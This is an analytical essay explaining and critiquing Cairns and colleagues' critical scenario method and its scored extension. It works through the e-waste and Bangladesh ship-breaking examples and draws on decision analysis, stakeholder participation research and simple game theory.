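*Problematizing international business futures through a 'critical scenario method'* (Cairns, Śliwa and Wright, 2010) proposes a procedure that considers everyone a scenario affects, whether or not those people are aware of it. The three wrote it for teachers of international business because they thought the leading textbooks treated pollution and job losses as obstacles for managers to get around, and rarely as reasons to question what the business is doing.

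The critical scenario method uses four questions from the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who based them on Aristotle's idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom. This is the ability to work out what it would be good to do in a particular situation. The team first builds four scenarios in the usual way. It then draws a table with a column for each scenario and a row for each party, and answers the questions as follows:

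- *Where are we going?* The scenarios at the head of the columns give four possible answers.
- *Is this development desirable?* In each cell, the team writes how the scenario would affect that party's interests and values.
- *What, if anything, should we do about it?* In the same cell, the team writes how the party would probably respond. "We" means the party in that row.
- *Who gains and who loses, and by which mechanisms of power?* At the foot of each column, the team names the main winners, the losers and those who hold key power.

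Cairns and colleagues illustrate the method with a textbook case about flat-panel televisions. The American firm Vizio searched the world for the cheapest manufacturers, and falling prices let many more people buy the new sets. The textbook mentions five groups: American consumers, South Korean panel makers, Chinese component makers, Mexican assemblers and blue-collar workers in high-cost countries. It describes only the blue-collar workers as losers.

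The paper extends the list to twelve groups. The additions include people harmed by the carbon emissions from powering the screens, the governments of countries that scrap old sets, campaign groups such as Greenpeace, and the media. They also include villagers in India and China who take apart discarded cathode-ray televisions, the bulky older kind, and burn the plastic off the components to recover metal. Each smashed screen contains four to six pounds of lead. Twelve groups are still too few for a full analysis, so the paper recommends dividing campaign groups and the media into individual organisations, each with its own agenda.

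The scenarios look about five years ahead and combine economic growth or stagnation with high or low environmental concern among Western consumers. The paper works out three of the rows:

| | Rich and green | Poor but green | Rich and insensitive | Poor and insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Village reclaimers** | They lose the work to regulated plants in rich countries and can do nothing about it. | They lose, because people scrap fewer sets and send those to regulated sites. | They do well, with plenty of old sets and little demand for cleaner disposal. | They get by, with little regulation but fewer sets. |
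| **US disposal sites** | They probably gain, because the government keeps disposal at home or in tightly regulated Singapore and can tax new sets to pay for it. | They probably gain, because the government supports domestic disposal, which also provides jobs. | Little changes. | Little changes. |
| **Vizio** | It probably does well. | It probably does well. | It probably does well. | It probably does well. |

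Vizio's row is the same throughout because the firm has only 75 core employees and can switch suppliers, products and production sites as conditions change. The reclaimers' fortunes depend entirely on which scenario occurs, and they cannot influence that. The textbook version leaves out the reclaimers and shows neither fact.

The paper also leaves a difficulty in the reclaimers' row unresolved. Reclaimers "do well" in the rich and insensitive future because they earn more, but they do so by smashing more screens and handling more lead. In the green futures they lose their income but avoid the lead. Whether they win or lose depends on how they would weigh money against health, which the students filling in the table have to guess. The example is an illustration, and the paper reports no trial of the method with a class.

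### What the win-or-lose table leaves out

In the 2015 article that added scoring to the method, Cairns and colleagues themselves criticise the 2010 version. It classes each party only as a winner or a loser, so the summary cannot show that a party loses slightly in one scenario and catastrophically in another. The team using it names those who hold key power but does not compare how much each party has. The team also does not examine what strategies a firm could choose from, or whether the firm would abandon its social responsibility commitments if its market became unstable. Cairns and colleagues conclude that the method helps people write scenarios but is too crude to guide decisions.

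The table also lets the parties respond to a scenario but not change it. Suppose the team writes that, in the rich and insensitive future, Greenpeace films children smashing screens and starts a boycott. If the boycott works, consumers start to care about disposal and the scenario is no longer insensitive. If the team leaves the scenario unchanged, it has tacitly assumed that the boycott fails. The same problem arises in the institute's table if a government responds to weak coordination by proposing a treaty. The method therefore includes stakeholders in the analysis but does not answer the objection that their choices should help determine the end states.

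This matters less for an inventory of harm. A team that wants to know who will suffer under weak coordination can take the weak coordination as given. The matrix encourages sorting parties by importance, and such a team also has to resist that. Cairns and colleagues reject the distinction between important and less important stakeholders and recommend aiming for the best outcome for the greatest number. That standard may not help the reclaimers, since people who buy televisions vastly outnumber them. The textbook that the 2010 paper criticises used a similar argument to excuse the job losses, saying that most economists think the gains from globalisation far outweigh the losses. Listing winners and losers separately is crude, but it stops a large gain for one group from hiding a loss for another.

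### Inviting people or imagining them

Students who write about reclaimers have probably never met one. Wright and colleagues argue that work on complex public problems must engage everyone involved or affected, including remote and often excluded people, and take account of future generations. A team will always have to imagine future generations, because they cannot attend a workshop, but the other parties could in principle speak for themselves.

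Wright and Cairns (2011), in *Understanding Stakeholder Viewpoints*, point out that different groups can attach very different meanings to the same words while believing that they speak the same language. An American regulator may understand "safe disposal" as keeping lead out of the groundwater, while a reclaimer may take it to mean losing his livelihood. A team that imagines the reclaimer's view instead of asking him is likely to write down the regulator's meaning for both.

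Scenario projects seldom include the general public. *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021) reviewed 30 articles about European projects, mostly on land use, water, energy and cities. Only five reported including citizens. The share among all scenario projects may well be lower, because the review searched for articles about participation and kept those that described it in detail. In a project on mountain farming in Switzerland, mainly teachers and pastors represented the public.

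Many of the articles are vague about how the organisers chose participants. Some teams drew up a list at their desks, and others asked the people they had invited to suggest more, which tends to produce a group of people who already know each other. The European project CLIMSAVE used a more careful procedure. Its researchers defined categories of people who affect the issue or are affected by it, set a minimum number for each, and only then looked for individuals, in order to reduce bias.

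People invited to a workshop may not attend. A Swedish forestry project invited 70 people to a half-day workshop, and 14 came. Many of the intended participants were small-scale entrepreneurs who could not afford unpaid time away from work. In another project, attendance fell from 57 at the first workshop to 9 at the second, then rose to 20 at the third. Interviews reach more people. In a project at a Slovak national park, only 2 of 40 people refused. But people interviewed separately cannot respond to one another, and they usually contribute information at the start without influencing the result.

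People who attend may still say little. At the Slovak park, about 95% of the minority participants had only a primary school education, and bad experiences at earlier public meetings inhibited them. One said that "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". Andersen and colleagues also found projects that gave participants nearly finished scenarios and let them change only small parts. They call this "strawman participation", Rodegher's term. It may be worse than leaving people out, since the organisers can then claim that participants endorsed the scenarios when they did not.

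PRELUDE, a land-use project for the European Environment Agency, gave participants much more control by making them fully responsible for the scenarios. They came to regard the scenarios as their own and looked for common solutions instead of repeating fixed positions. This helps if the aim is agreement, but it is a drawback when trying to anticipate conflict, because a group that is getting on well may leave conflict out of the story. Researchers on other projects complained that participants who did not know enough about outside factors produced implausible storylines.

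There is little evidence that participation has lasting effects. The projects that Andersen and colleagues reviewed used stakeholders mostly to identify and rank driving forces, and less often to decide how to respond to the results. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect their reliance on academic articles. In one Swiss project, politicians made little use of the findings, and the researchers concluded that they should have involved the politicians from the beginning. Cairns and Wright's record is mixed. They and their colleagues reflected on a climate adaptation project in *Scenario method and stakeholder engagement* (2013), and subtitled a 2017 paper on regional regeneration "A case study of limited success". Their *Making scenario interventions matter* (2019) directly addresses power and rationality in scenario work. In 2010, Cairns and colleagues had already acknowledged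 that powerful actors can block the changes a scenario exercise recommends, and inviting the powerless does not remove that obstacle.

The case for inviting people is strongest when the team needs to know how a scenario would affect them. Reclaimers know better than any student what they would give up to avoid lead poisoning. Consulting people directly can also uncover new options. Cairns and colleagues describe a dispute over a proposed coal mine in Malaysia, where asking the parties about their objectives led to policy alternatives that all of them could accept.

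The case is weaker where the team needs to predict what a powerful party will do. An AI developer that intends to evade inspections has a strong reason to hide this at the institute's workshop, and a government may not send anyone. The team can have people play the roles of absent parties or infer their aims. Cairns and colleagues cite negotiation studies in which analysts formally scored objectives to anticipate the other side's actions. The analysts did this without being able to question the other side, even where it may have been concealing what it wanted.

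## Scoring objectives and power to predict what each actor will do

Cairns and colleagues bring this kind of scoring into scenario work with the augmented critical scenario method. In place of the win-or-lose table of 2010, the team gives each party two kinds of number: how fully it achieves its objectives, and how much power it has to carry out a particular strategy. There are nine stages:

1. Write the scenarios.
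2. List the stakeholders and what each wants.
3. Score how fully each stakeholder would achieve its objectives in each scenario if nobody took any new action.
4. Find the strategies open to each stakeholder that falls well short.
5. Score those strategies in the same way.
6. Rate the stakeholder's power to carry out each strategy.
7. Plot the scores against the power ratings and judge which strategy the stakeholder would choose.
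8. Work out what these choices do to everyone.
9. Change the scores, weights and power ratings to see whether the conclusions survive.

The arithmetic comes from decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into small judgements and recombines them. Goodwin and Wright (2001), in *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning*, had already shown how an organisation could use it to compare its own strategies across scenarios. Applying it to other parties is harder because the analyst has to supply their preferences.

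### Three parties and the ship-breaking yards

The worked example is the disposal of old ships. Many end up on beaches in Bangladesh, where labourers, some of them children, cut them up in dangerous and polluting conditions. Cairns and colleagues call this "dirty" breaking, as opposed to "green" breaking in cleaner yards. They take the case from Cairns's *A critical scenario analysis of end-of-life ship disposal* (2014), which argued that most of the workers would remain at the bottom of the economic pyramid in any future of the industry unless society and politics changed radically in Bangladesh and globally.

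In stage 1 the team crosses two factors, the effectiveness of global regulation and Bangladesh's commitment to green practices:

| | Bangladesh commits | Bangladesh does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective global regulation** | Global Cooperation: shipowners have to use green breakers, India and Pakistan also stop breaking ships on beaches, and Bangladesh receives investment and aid. | World Divided: a binding accord keeps the big shipping companies' vessels out of dirty yards. Bangladesh's yards stay open and break a dwindling supply of smaller, older ships from elsewhere. |
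| **Ineffective global regulation** | Bangladesh Goes Alone: the government bans breaking on beaches, but it carries on in India and Pakistan and starts up in Africa. | Business-as-Usual: dirty breaking continues as before. |

For stage 2, Cairns and colleagues invent three parties based on published reports about the industry. GlobeTrade is a global shipping company that wants profits but worries about its reputation with large investors. GreenWorld is an environmental group that wants to end dirty breaking and sometimes acts outside the law. The workers support families in northern Bangladesh, where there is little other work. They want both income and safety but put income first.

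The analyst has to separate what a party wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. For example, a factory's neighbours may want less sulphur dioxide in the air only because they want to stay healthy. Cairns and colleagues draw a network of five linked objectives for GlobeTrade. The network shows that buying efficient new ships reduces the fleet's emissions but leaves more old ships to break up, a conflict that a simple list would not show.

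They then score only two objectives, high profits and little dirty shipbreaking. Because they leave out fleet emissions, GlobeTrade loses no points for running old, inefficient ships longer. The choice of objectives therefore influences the prediction before anyone estimates any numbers.

### From preferences to a single score

Each objective has a scale from 0 (no achievement) to 10 (complete achievement). On GlobeTrade's profit scale, a loss of $15 million a year scores 0 and a profit of $180 million scores 10. On its scale for dirty breaking, 1.5 million tons of its ships a year scores 0 and zero tons scores 10. The scales are linear, so a profit of $141 million scores 10 × (141 + 15) / 195 = 8.

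Decision analysts call these global scales because their ends are the worst and best outcomes the party could realistically face. A local scale runs only from the worst to the best of the options being compared. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, argues that local scales tend to exaggerate small differences. But a global scale can be too wide. On a scale from a $50 billion loss to a $50 billion profit, profits of $2 million and $4 million would get almost the same score. People more often make the range too narrow, and Cairns and colleagues suggest asking several experts and having them think of reasons the result might fall outside it.

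The team then needs to know how GlobeTrade would trade one objective against the other. Whether profit matters more than pollution depends on how much of each is at stake, so the analyst compares the swing in profit from its worst level to its best with the swing in dirty breaking from 1.5 million tons to none. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, treats this "swing weighting" as the critical part of the technique because it accounts for the distance between best and worst as well as the importance of each criterion.

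Cairns and colleagues judge that GlobeTrade would prefer the profit swing and give it a raw weight of 10. They consider the swing on avoiding dirty breaking two-thirds as attractive, so its raw weight is 6.67. Dividing each raw weight by their sum, 16.67, gives weights of 0.6 for profit and 0.4 for avoiding dirty breaking.

The weights are easier to judge when converted to money, because a manager could say whether a dollar amount per ton sounds right for a company like this, while few could say whether a weight of 0.4 does. If removing 1.5 million tons from dirty yards is worth two-thirds of a $195 million swing in profit, GlobeTrade would give up $130 million a year to do it, or about $87 a ton. Cairns and colleagues put the worst result at a $15 million loss when they set the scale, but at a $5 million loss when they compare the swings. Using the second figure would reduce the $130 million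 to about $123 million.

The weighted score is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. In Global Cooperation it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8. The table gives GlobeTrade's scores before anyone takes new action:

| | Global Cooperation | World Divided | Bangladesh Goes Alone | Business-as-Usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (weight 0.6) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Avoiding dirty breaking (weight 0.4) | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
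| **Weighted score** | **5.8** | **3.6** | **4.4** | **4.8** |

In the same order, GreenWorld scores 10.0, 6.6, 4.6 and 0.0, and the workers score 4.5, 1.8, 0.9 and 9.1. Scores can be compared across scenarios for one party but not between parties, because a move from 0 to 10 may mean far more to a labourer than to a shipping company. Adding the parties' scores together therefore doesn't identify the best scenario overall.

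A weighted sum also requires what decision analysts call mutual preference independence. GlobeTrade's preference for higher profits must not depend on how much pollution it causes, and its preferences about pollution must not depend on its profits. A company that starts to care about pollution only once its profits are safe would break this condition, and the sum would misrepresent what it wants.

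### Strategies and the power to carry them out

GlobeTrade scores well below 10 everywhere, so in stage 4 Cairns and colleagues identify three strategies it could use. The first is to order new ships and send the old ones straight to green breakers. The second is to order new ships and sell the old ones on the open market through agents who promise green disposal. The third is to run its ships to the end of their lives and then sell them on the open market, and they will probably end up on a dirty beach.

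The agents' promises are unreliable. Cairns and colleagues mention a former cruise ship, illegally exported from the United States, that reached India under the name Platinum II. Breakers there dismantled it on a beach despite court orders.

GreenWorld's only strategy is to campaign for green breaking and the closure of the dirty yards. The workers have no option but to carry on.

Stage 5 repeats the scoring for each strategy. In Business-as-Usual, keeping the old ships earns the highest profit on the scale and causes the most dirty breaking, so it scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0. Green disposal has the lowest profit and no dirty breaking, and scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0. The next table adds the power ratings from stage 6 in brackets, and the scores for no new action from stage 3:

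| GlobeTrade's strategy | Global Cooperation | World Divided | Bangladesh Goes Alone | Business-as-Usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ships, green breakers | 8.2 (10) | 7.6 (8) | 6.4 (6) | 4.0 (4) |
| New ships, open market | not available | 3.4 (7) | 4.0 (7) | 3.6 (4) |
| Keep ships to the end | not available | not available | 5.6 (5) | 6.0 (7) |
| No new action | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Power here is the probability that a party could carry out a given strategy in a given scenario, so a rating of 4 means a 40% chance. GlobeTrade has little power to choose green disposal in Business-as-Usual because competitors with dirtier practices could undercut its freight rates. Its power to keep old ships is 7 rather than 10 because GreenWorld could damage its reputation. The workers' ratings across the four scenarios are 0, 2, 0 and 8, since their only power is to supply labour that is still in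 demand.

This definition usefully separates the ability to act from the benefit of acting, but it produces some odd results. GreenWorld gets 10 in every scenario, even Business-as-Usual, where it achieves nothing, because nobody can stop it from campaigning. Anyone who mistook the rating for influence would think GreenWorld was the strongest party in the scenario it likes least. The rating also depends on how the team words the strategy. If GreenWorld's strategy were to close the yards rather than campaign for their closure, its power in Business-as-Usual would be near 0.

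Cairns and colleagues also give the ratings two meanings. They describe the 4 for green disposal as the probability that GlobeTrade would consider it feasible, and the 7 for keeping old ships as the probability that GlobeTrade would pursue that strategy. The second description cannot be right, because the strategies exclude one another. The probabilities of pursuing them can add up to at most 10 out of 10, but the ratings in Bangladesh Goes Alone add up to 18. The ratings make sense only as separate probabilities that the actor would be able to carry out each strategy.

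The scoring may also count competition twice. The stated reason for green disposal's low power in Business-as-Usual is that its rivals are cheaper, which is presumably also one reason its profit score there is 0.

In stage 7 the team plots each strategy's score against its power. The best position is the top right, or "north-east", where both are high. In Global Cooperation GlobeTrade has only one strategy, green disposal. Green disposal has both the highest score and the highest power in World Divided, and keeping the old ships leads on both in Business-as-Usual. In Bangladesh Goes Alone the choice is unclear, because green disposal scores higher (6.4 against 4.0) but selling on the open market has more power (7 against 6). Cairns and colleagues leave this choice open. They expect a party to choose the highest-scoring strategy when power is equal, but give no rule for weighing power against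 score.

### Multiplying power by score

If power is a probability, the obvious rule is to multiply it by the score. Cairns and colleagues do not do this, and the result depends on an assumption about what happens when an attempt fails. If *p* is the probability of being able to carry out a strategy, *s* its score and *f* the score after a failed attempt, the expected score is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

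Multiplying power by score and stopping there amounts to setting *f* at 0. GlobeTrade would then get nothing it wants if green disposal proved impossible, although it scores 4.4 by taking no new action at all. A more natural assumption is that a failed attempt leaves it where it started, at 4.4:

| Strategy in Bangladesh Goes Alone | If failure scores 0 | If failure scores 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New ships, green breakers | 0.6 × 6.4 = 3.84 | 3.84 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 5.60 |
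| New ships, open market | 0.7 × 4.0 = 2.80 | 2.80 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 4.12 |
| Keep ships to the end | 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.80 | 2.80 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 5.00 |
| No new action | 4.40 | 4.40 |

Green disposal is the best of the three strategies in both columns, so multiplying settles the unclear case. But in the first column GlobeTrade would do better by taking no new action, since that cannot fail. Green disposal beats inaction only if a failed attempt leaves the company with a score above 1.4. A firm that had ordered expensive ships and then lost its customers to cheaper rivals might well score below that.

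The comparison also rules out the open-market strategy because it scores 4.0, below the 4.4 for no new action. More power to carry it out only makes GlobeTrade more likely to harm itself. Cairns and colleagues see a real choice between this strategy and green disposal because they leave inaction off their chart.

Averaging also leaves out a party's attitude to risk, because weighted scores measure only how much the party likes each outcome when it is certain to happen. A cautious board might prefer a guaranteed score of 4.4 to a gamble with an average of 5.6. Decision analysts normally use a different measure, utility, for uncertain outcomes, but Cairns and colleagues avoid it to keep the method simple.

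Averaging may be unnecessary if GlobeTrade can find out what is possible before it commits. It would then choose the best available strategy, which is green disposal if possible, otherwise keeping its ships, and otherwise no change. If the obstacles are independent, the probabilities are 60% for green disposal, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% for keeping the ships, and 20% for no change. These probabilities are more useful for a storyline than a single prediction, because the team can see that the two less likely branches together make up 40% of cases.

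### Who gains and who loses

In stage 8 the team works out what the choices do to everyone. Cairns and colleagues say that a scenario reaches "equilibrium" in one of three ways:

- External events satisfy everyone's objectives, and nobody with power needs to act.
- The parties with power act to improve their own position, and nobody loses through the opposed actions of someone more powerful.
- The parties with power act to improve their own position, at the expense of those without it.

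Cairns and colleagues put Global Cooperation in the last group. GlobeTrade scores 8.2 with green disposal and GreenWorld scores 10, but most of the workers lose their jobs when the dirty yards close. New green yards would probably employ fewer people. Cairns and colleagues think the Bangladeshi government would have to create other work, and could do so only with help from richer governments and organisations.

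These three states classify outcomes by who gains and who loses. In game theory, "equilibrium" means an outcome that would last, which this classification does not establish. Cairns and colleagues also call the middle state "akin to" a Pareto optimal outcome, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. But their description fits a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and harms nobody, and further improvements might still be possible.

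The scores show that the method makes only one pass. In Bangladesh Goes Alone, GlobeTrade's score of 2 for dirty breaking means that 1.2 million tons of its ships go to dirty yards each year. If GlobeTrade switches to green breakers, the figure falls to zero. Yet GreenWorld, which exists to reduce dirty breaking, scores 4.6 both before and after the switch. One company's ships may make little difference to the world total, but Cairns and colleagues do not calculate this. In all four scenarios, GreenWorld and the workers have the same scores at the end of the analysis as at stage 3.

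A second round could change the prediction for Business-as-Usual if GreenWorld sees that GlobeTrade means to keep its old ships and campaigns effectively enough to prevent it. GlobeTrade still would not turn to green breakers, because taking no new action scores 4.8 and green disposal only 4.0. GreenWorld would have to make dirty disposal expensive to change that choice. Compared with keeping the ships, green disposal costs GlobeTrade $195 million a year in profit and avoids pollution that the company values at $130 million. A campaign that cut the profits from dirty disposal by more than $65 million a year would therefore make green disposal the better option for GlobeTrade.

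Cairns and colleagues assume that GreenWorld's actions would not significantly affect GlobeTrade's returns. They also cite Greenpeace's campaign against Shell over the Brent Spar oil platform, where campaigners forced a large company to change course. Whether GreenWorld could do the same is a central question for the storyline, and the team would have to repeat the analysis to answer it.

### How much depends on the weights

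Stage 9 tests whether the predictions survive changes in the estimates. Cairns and colleagues ask what would make GlobeTrade choose green disposal in Business-as-Usual. Let *w* be the weight on avoiding dirty breaking, so that profit has a weight of 1 − *w*. Then

- green disposal scores 0 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w* = 10*w*
- keeping old ships scores 10 × (1 − *w*) + 0 × *w* = 10 − 10*w*

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.5, so green disposal scores higher only when *w* is above 0.5. On the chart, it is north-east of keeping the ships only if its power rating also rises from 4 to above 7. Cairns and colleagues conclude that a slight change in the weights would be enough to give green disposal the higher score, but that the increase in power would be harder to achieve because of strong competition and low freight rates.

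Moving *w* from 0.4 to 0.5 is a larger change than it looks. It makes GlobeTrade willing to pay 50% more to avoid dirty breaking, an increase few companies would consider slight. The value it puts on avoiding dirty breaking rises from two-thirds of the profit swing to all of it, or from $130 million to $195 million a year ($87 to $130 a ton).

But green disposal needs more power because it is required to win on both axes of the chart. Under the expected-score formula, if a failed attempt leads to no new action, the weight matters much more than the power. GlobeTrade prefers green disposal once *w* exceeds about 0.53 if the option's power stays at 4, and raising that power to 10 lowers the threshold only to about 0.48. An analyst who accepts this rule would spend less time on whether GlobeTrade could afford green disposal and more on how much the company wants it.

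The same algebra applies to Bangladesh Goes Alone, for which Cairns and colleagues report no sensitivity test. Green disposal scores 4 + 6*w* and keeping the ships scores 8 − 6*w*, so green disposal scores higher only if *w* is above one-third. In the other two scenarios the weights make no difference, because green disposal is either the only strategy or the better one on both objectives. All four predictions therefore hold if GlobeTrade values avoiding dirty breaking at $65 to $130 a ton. This range is fairly wide, and a team could look for evidence that a real company falls inside it.

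The scales need the same scrutiny as the weights. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that, with fixed weights, the ranking of the options depends on the scoring scales. In the ship-breaking case, an analyst might raise the top of GlobeTrade's profit scale from $180 million to $375 million, to be safe, and leave the weights unchanged. In Business-as-Usual, the $180 million from keeping the old ships would then score 5 instead of 10, and the weighted score would fall from 6.0 to 3.0. Green disposal would still have a weighted score of 4.0, so it would become the predicted choice even though nothing about the company had changed.

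The analyst can avoid this by comparing the swings again. The profit swing is now twice as large, so its raw weight should double to 20, which makes the weights 0.75 and 0.25. Keeping the ships then scores 3.75 and green disposal scores 2.5, which restores the original prediction.

### Guessing what other people value

Cairns and colleagues describe the scores as their own "value-laden assessments", based on secondary sources. They show their full working only for GlobeTrade. The workers score 4.5 in Global Cooperation and 0.9 in Bangladesh Goes Alone, although in both most of them lose their jobs and have no alternatives. Aid and investment might account for the gap, but the paper does not explain it.

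They defend guessing by citing the negotiation studies, one of which was about international standards for oil tankers. But negotiators soon hear the other side's answer and can correct a wrong guess. A scenario team that is wrong about GlobeTrade's preferences in 2035 may not find out for years. An AI safety institute would have the same problem with a foreign government. It might know exactly what the government could do but have little idea how the government would weigh a lead in AI against the risk of an accident.

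Preferences can also differ between scenarios. Cairns and colleagues keep the weights constant but admit that this may be wrong if, for example, the public tolerates pollution in one scenario but not in another. Wright and colleagues report that constant weights caused problems when Montibeller and colleagues applied Goodwin and Wright's earlier method in 2006. Montibeller and colleagues suggested improvements, which Ram and Montibeller later used in three public-sector cases in Trinidad and Tobago.

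Setting separate weights for each scenario adds work. GlobeTrade alone already takes 36 judgements: 8 scores before any action, 18 for its strategies, 9 power ratings and a comparison of the two swings. Assessing a dozen parties in the same detail would take more than 400. Schroeder and Lambert's shortcut is to set the weights for one base scenario, then say only whether each weight should go up or down in the others, and whether by a little or a lot.

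There is very little evidence of how well the method works in practice. The illustrative ship-breaking case uses invented parties, so its predictions cannot be compared with real decisions. Cairns and colleagues also taught the method to executive MBA students, who each applied it to an issue in their own organisation. The students said informally that it took a lot of time but was clear and easy to follow, and that dealing subjectively with many stakeholders was both challenging and instructive. Some found that thinking about remote people affected by their organisation raised ethical questions about its business model. These comments suggest that managers can use the method and may learn from it, but they are not evidence of whether it predicts behaviour better than ordinary discussion does.

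Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2019 review (Wright et al.) also developed the method, but the review describes it in a single sentence and reports no application. The University of Bath's page for the article by Cairns and colleagues lists 43 citations, which measure academic interest rather than use of the method.

### When the parties can change the scenario

Both factors in the ship-breaking case are decisions, like the institute's coordination axis. Governments make and enforce global regulations, and Bangladesh's commitment to green practices is largely up to its government. In the Bangladesh Goes Alone scenario, that government bans beach breaking under pressure from campaigners. The scoring doesn't cover any of these choices.

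The two factors are not independent either. The Hong Kong Convention, a 2009 treaty on safe ship recycling, could take effect only after at least 15 states with 40% of the world's merchant tonnage joined. These states also needed enough recycling capacity to handle 3% of their own fleets' tonnage. *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023), a notice from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, reports that Bangladesh and Liberia met the remaining conditions when they joined on 26 June 2023. Liberia supplied the missing tonnage. The members' recycling volume came to 3.31%, and they would probably have missed the 3% without Bangladesh, one of the world's largest ship-recycling countries. Bangladesh's commitment thus helped bring the global rules into force.

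The treaty took effect two years later, and IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* lists India and Pakistan among its 24 parties. This does not prove that the world has reached Global Cooperation, because the outcome would be closer to World Divided if Bangladesh did not enforce the treaty it signed.

The scored parties in the ship-breaking case also do not include Norway, the IMO or the government of Bangladesh, all of which appear in the treaty's history. Norway had paid about $4 million since 2015 for an IMO project to improve ship recycling in Bangladesh, and participants at an IMO meeting said the project had played a significant part in the country's decision to join the treaty. The IMO ran the project, so it had an interest in that claim.

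Cairns and colleagues recognise that a party may try to change the scenario. They say that if GlobeTrade wanted to dispose of its ships cleanly in Business-as-Usual, it would have to use its influence to steer others towards Global Cooperation. They do not score this as a strategy, although their numbers make it possible to do so. GlobeTrade's best score is 6.0 in Business-as-Usual and 8.2 in Global Cooperation. At GlobeTrade's own weights, the 2.2-point difference is worth about $71 million a year, so even a 10% chance of changing the scenario would be worth about $7 million a year.

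The workers' score would fall from 9.1 to 4.5, giving them good reason to resist. In March 2009, four days after campaigners celebrated a High Court ruling against breaking ships on Bangladesh's beaches, a newspaper reported that thousands of people had formed a human chain in Chittagong to save the industry. Cairns and colleagues cite the report as evidence that the workers want jobs no matter what, but it is also evidence that the workers had a strategy.

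## Working out how actors anticipate and react to one another

The people who formed the human chain in Chittagong were reacting to the campaigners' victory in court. The campaigners could have expected this, since many of the labourers could find no other work. A team that scores each actor's choice separately misses such reactions, as well as cases where an actor foresees a reaction and changes its plans to avoid it.

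Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, compares every combination of the actors' choices. Stakeholder influence maps trace the chain of responses that follows one decision. The French method MACTOR uses matrices to work out who can put pressure on whom and who is likely to side with whom.

### A company that expects a campaign

Cairns and colleagues suggest that a game-theory matrix could show how each party's weighted scores depend on what the others do. They leave open how to add one without making their method too laborious. Their ship-breaking scores are enough to build a small example for the Business-as-Usual scenario.

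The team first lists the players and their options. GlobeTrade, the shipping company, can keep its old ships to the end and sell them on the open market, or replace them and send the old ones to green breakers. GreenWorld can campaign against companies whose ships end up on the beaches, or save its money. The team then judges how much each player would like each of the four possible outcomes.

The example drops Cairns and colleagues' assumption that a campaign would hardly affect GlobeTrade's returns. Keeping the old ships has a weighted score of 0.6 × *r*, where *r* is the company's score for returns. Without a campaign, this weighted score is 6.0. Green disposal scores 4.0, so GlobeTrade prefers it once *r* falls below 4.0 / 0.6, or about 6.7, which corresponds to a loss of $65 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the campaign reduces *r* to 5 and also pushes the company's other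 dirty options below 4.0. Keeping the old ships would then have a weighted score of 3.0.

GreenWorld's preferences are invented too. In one version, campaigning only costs it money, while in the other, a campaign against a polluter raises more in donations than it costs.

| Outcome | GlobeTrade's score | GreenWorld's ranking if campaigns only cost money | GreenWorld's ranking if they also attract donations |
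|---|---|---|---|
| Green disposal, no campaign | 4.0 | 1st | 1st |
| Green disposal, campaign | 4.0 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Old ships kept, no campaign | 6.0 | 3rd | 4th |
| Old ships kept, campaign | 3.0 | 4th | 3rd |

An actor's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. If GreenWorld campaigns, GlobeTrade's best response is green disposal (4.0 against 3.0). If GreenWorld does not campaign, GlobeTrade's best response is to keep the ships (6.0 against 4.0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each actor's choice is a best response to the others', so no actor can do better by changing only its own choice.

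If a campaign costs GreenWorld money and gains it nothing, GreenWorld is better off without one whatever GlobeTrade does. In the only equilibrium, GlobeTrade keeps its ships and GreenWorld stays quiet. GreenWorld could threaten a campaign, and GlobeTrade would go green if it believed the threat. But once the ships were on the beach, carrying out the threat would only cost GreenWorld money. A threat is credible only if the actor would want to carry it out when the time came, or could no longer avoid doing so.

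GreenWorld could make its threat credible by raising money that it is allowed to spend only on this campaign. It might also campaign against one company at a loss so that the next ten believe its threats. A storyline in which GlobeTrade gives in to a threat should therefore include whatever made the company believe it.

If campaigns attract donations, GreenWorld would want to campaign against a dirty GlobeTrade. Suppose GlobeTrade decides first, and GreenWorld sees the decision before setting its budget. GlobeTrade can then predict how GreenWorld would respond to each option. Keeping the ships would bring a campaign and a score of 3.0, while green disposal would bring no campaign and a score of 4.0, so GlobeTrade chooses green disposal. A team looking for an event that triggered the change would find none, because GlobeTrade changed its policy to prevent a campaign that had not yet happened.

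The order of moves also affects who pays. If GreenWorld has to commit itself first, it pays for a campaign and GlobeTrade goes green. If both must decide without knowing the other's choice, none of the four outcomes is an equilibrium, because GreenWorld wants to campaign only when GlobeTrade is dirty, and GlobeTrade wants to be green only when there is a campaign. GlobeTrade then has to estimate the probability *q* of a campaign. Keeping the ships has an expected score of 3.0*q* + 6.0(1 − *q*), which is below 4.0 when *q* is more than two-thirds. A believable storyline might have GlobeTrade change its policy several times as GreenWorld's funds rise and fall.

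A team that adds such a game to the scoring method must also change the power ratings. GlobeTrade's rating of 7 for keeping its old ships already accounts for the danger from campaigners, so leaving it unchanged would count that danger twice. Cairns and colleagues note that, at an equilibrium, each party may have complete power to pursue its strategy, given the other's reaction.

The matrix grows quickly as choices and actors are added. Cairns and colleagues suggest representing a continuous choice by a few points, such as campaign budgets of $50, $75 or $100 million. With these three budgets and GlobeTrade's four options, including no new action, there are 12 outcomes and 24 scores to judge, one per actor for each outcome. If the workers can either protest or stay at work, there are 24 outcomes and 72 scores, and four scenarios would need 288 scores. A team is better off building a small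 game around the one or two events that most affect its storyline.

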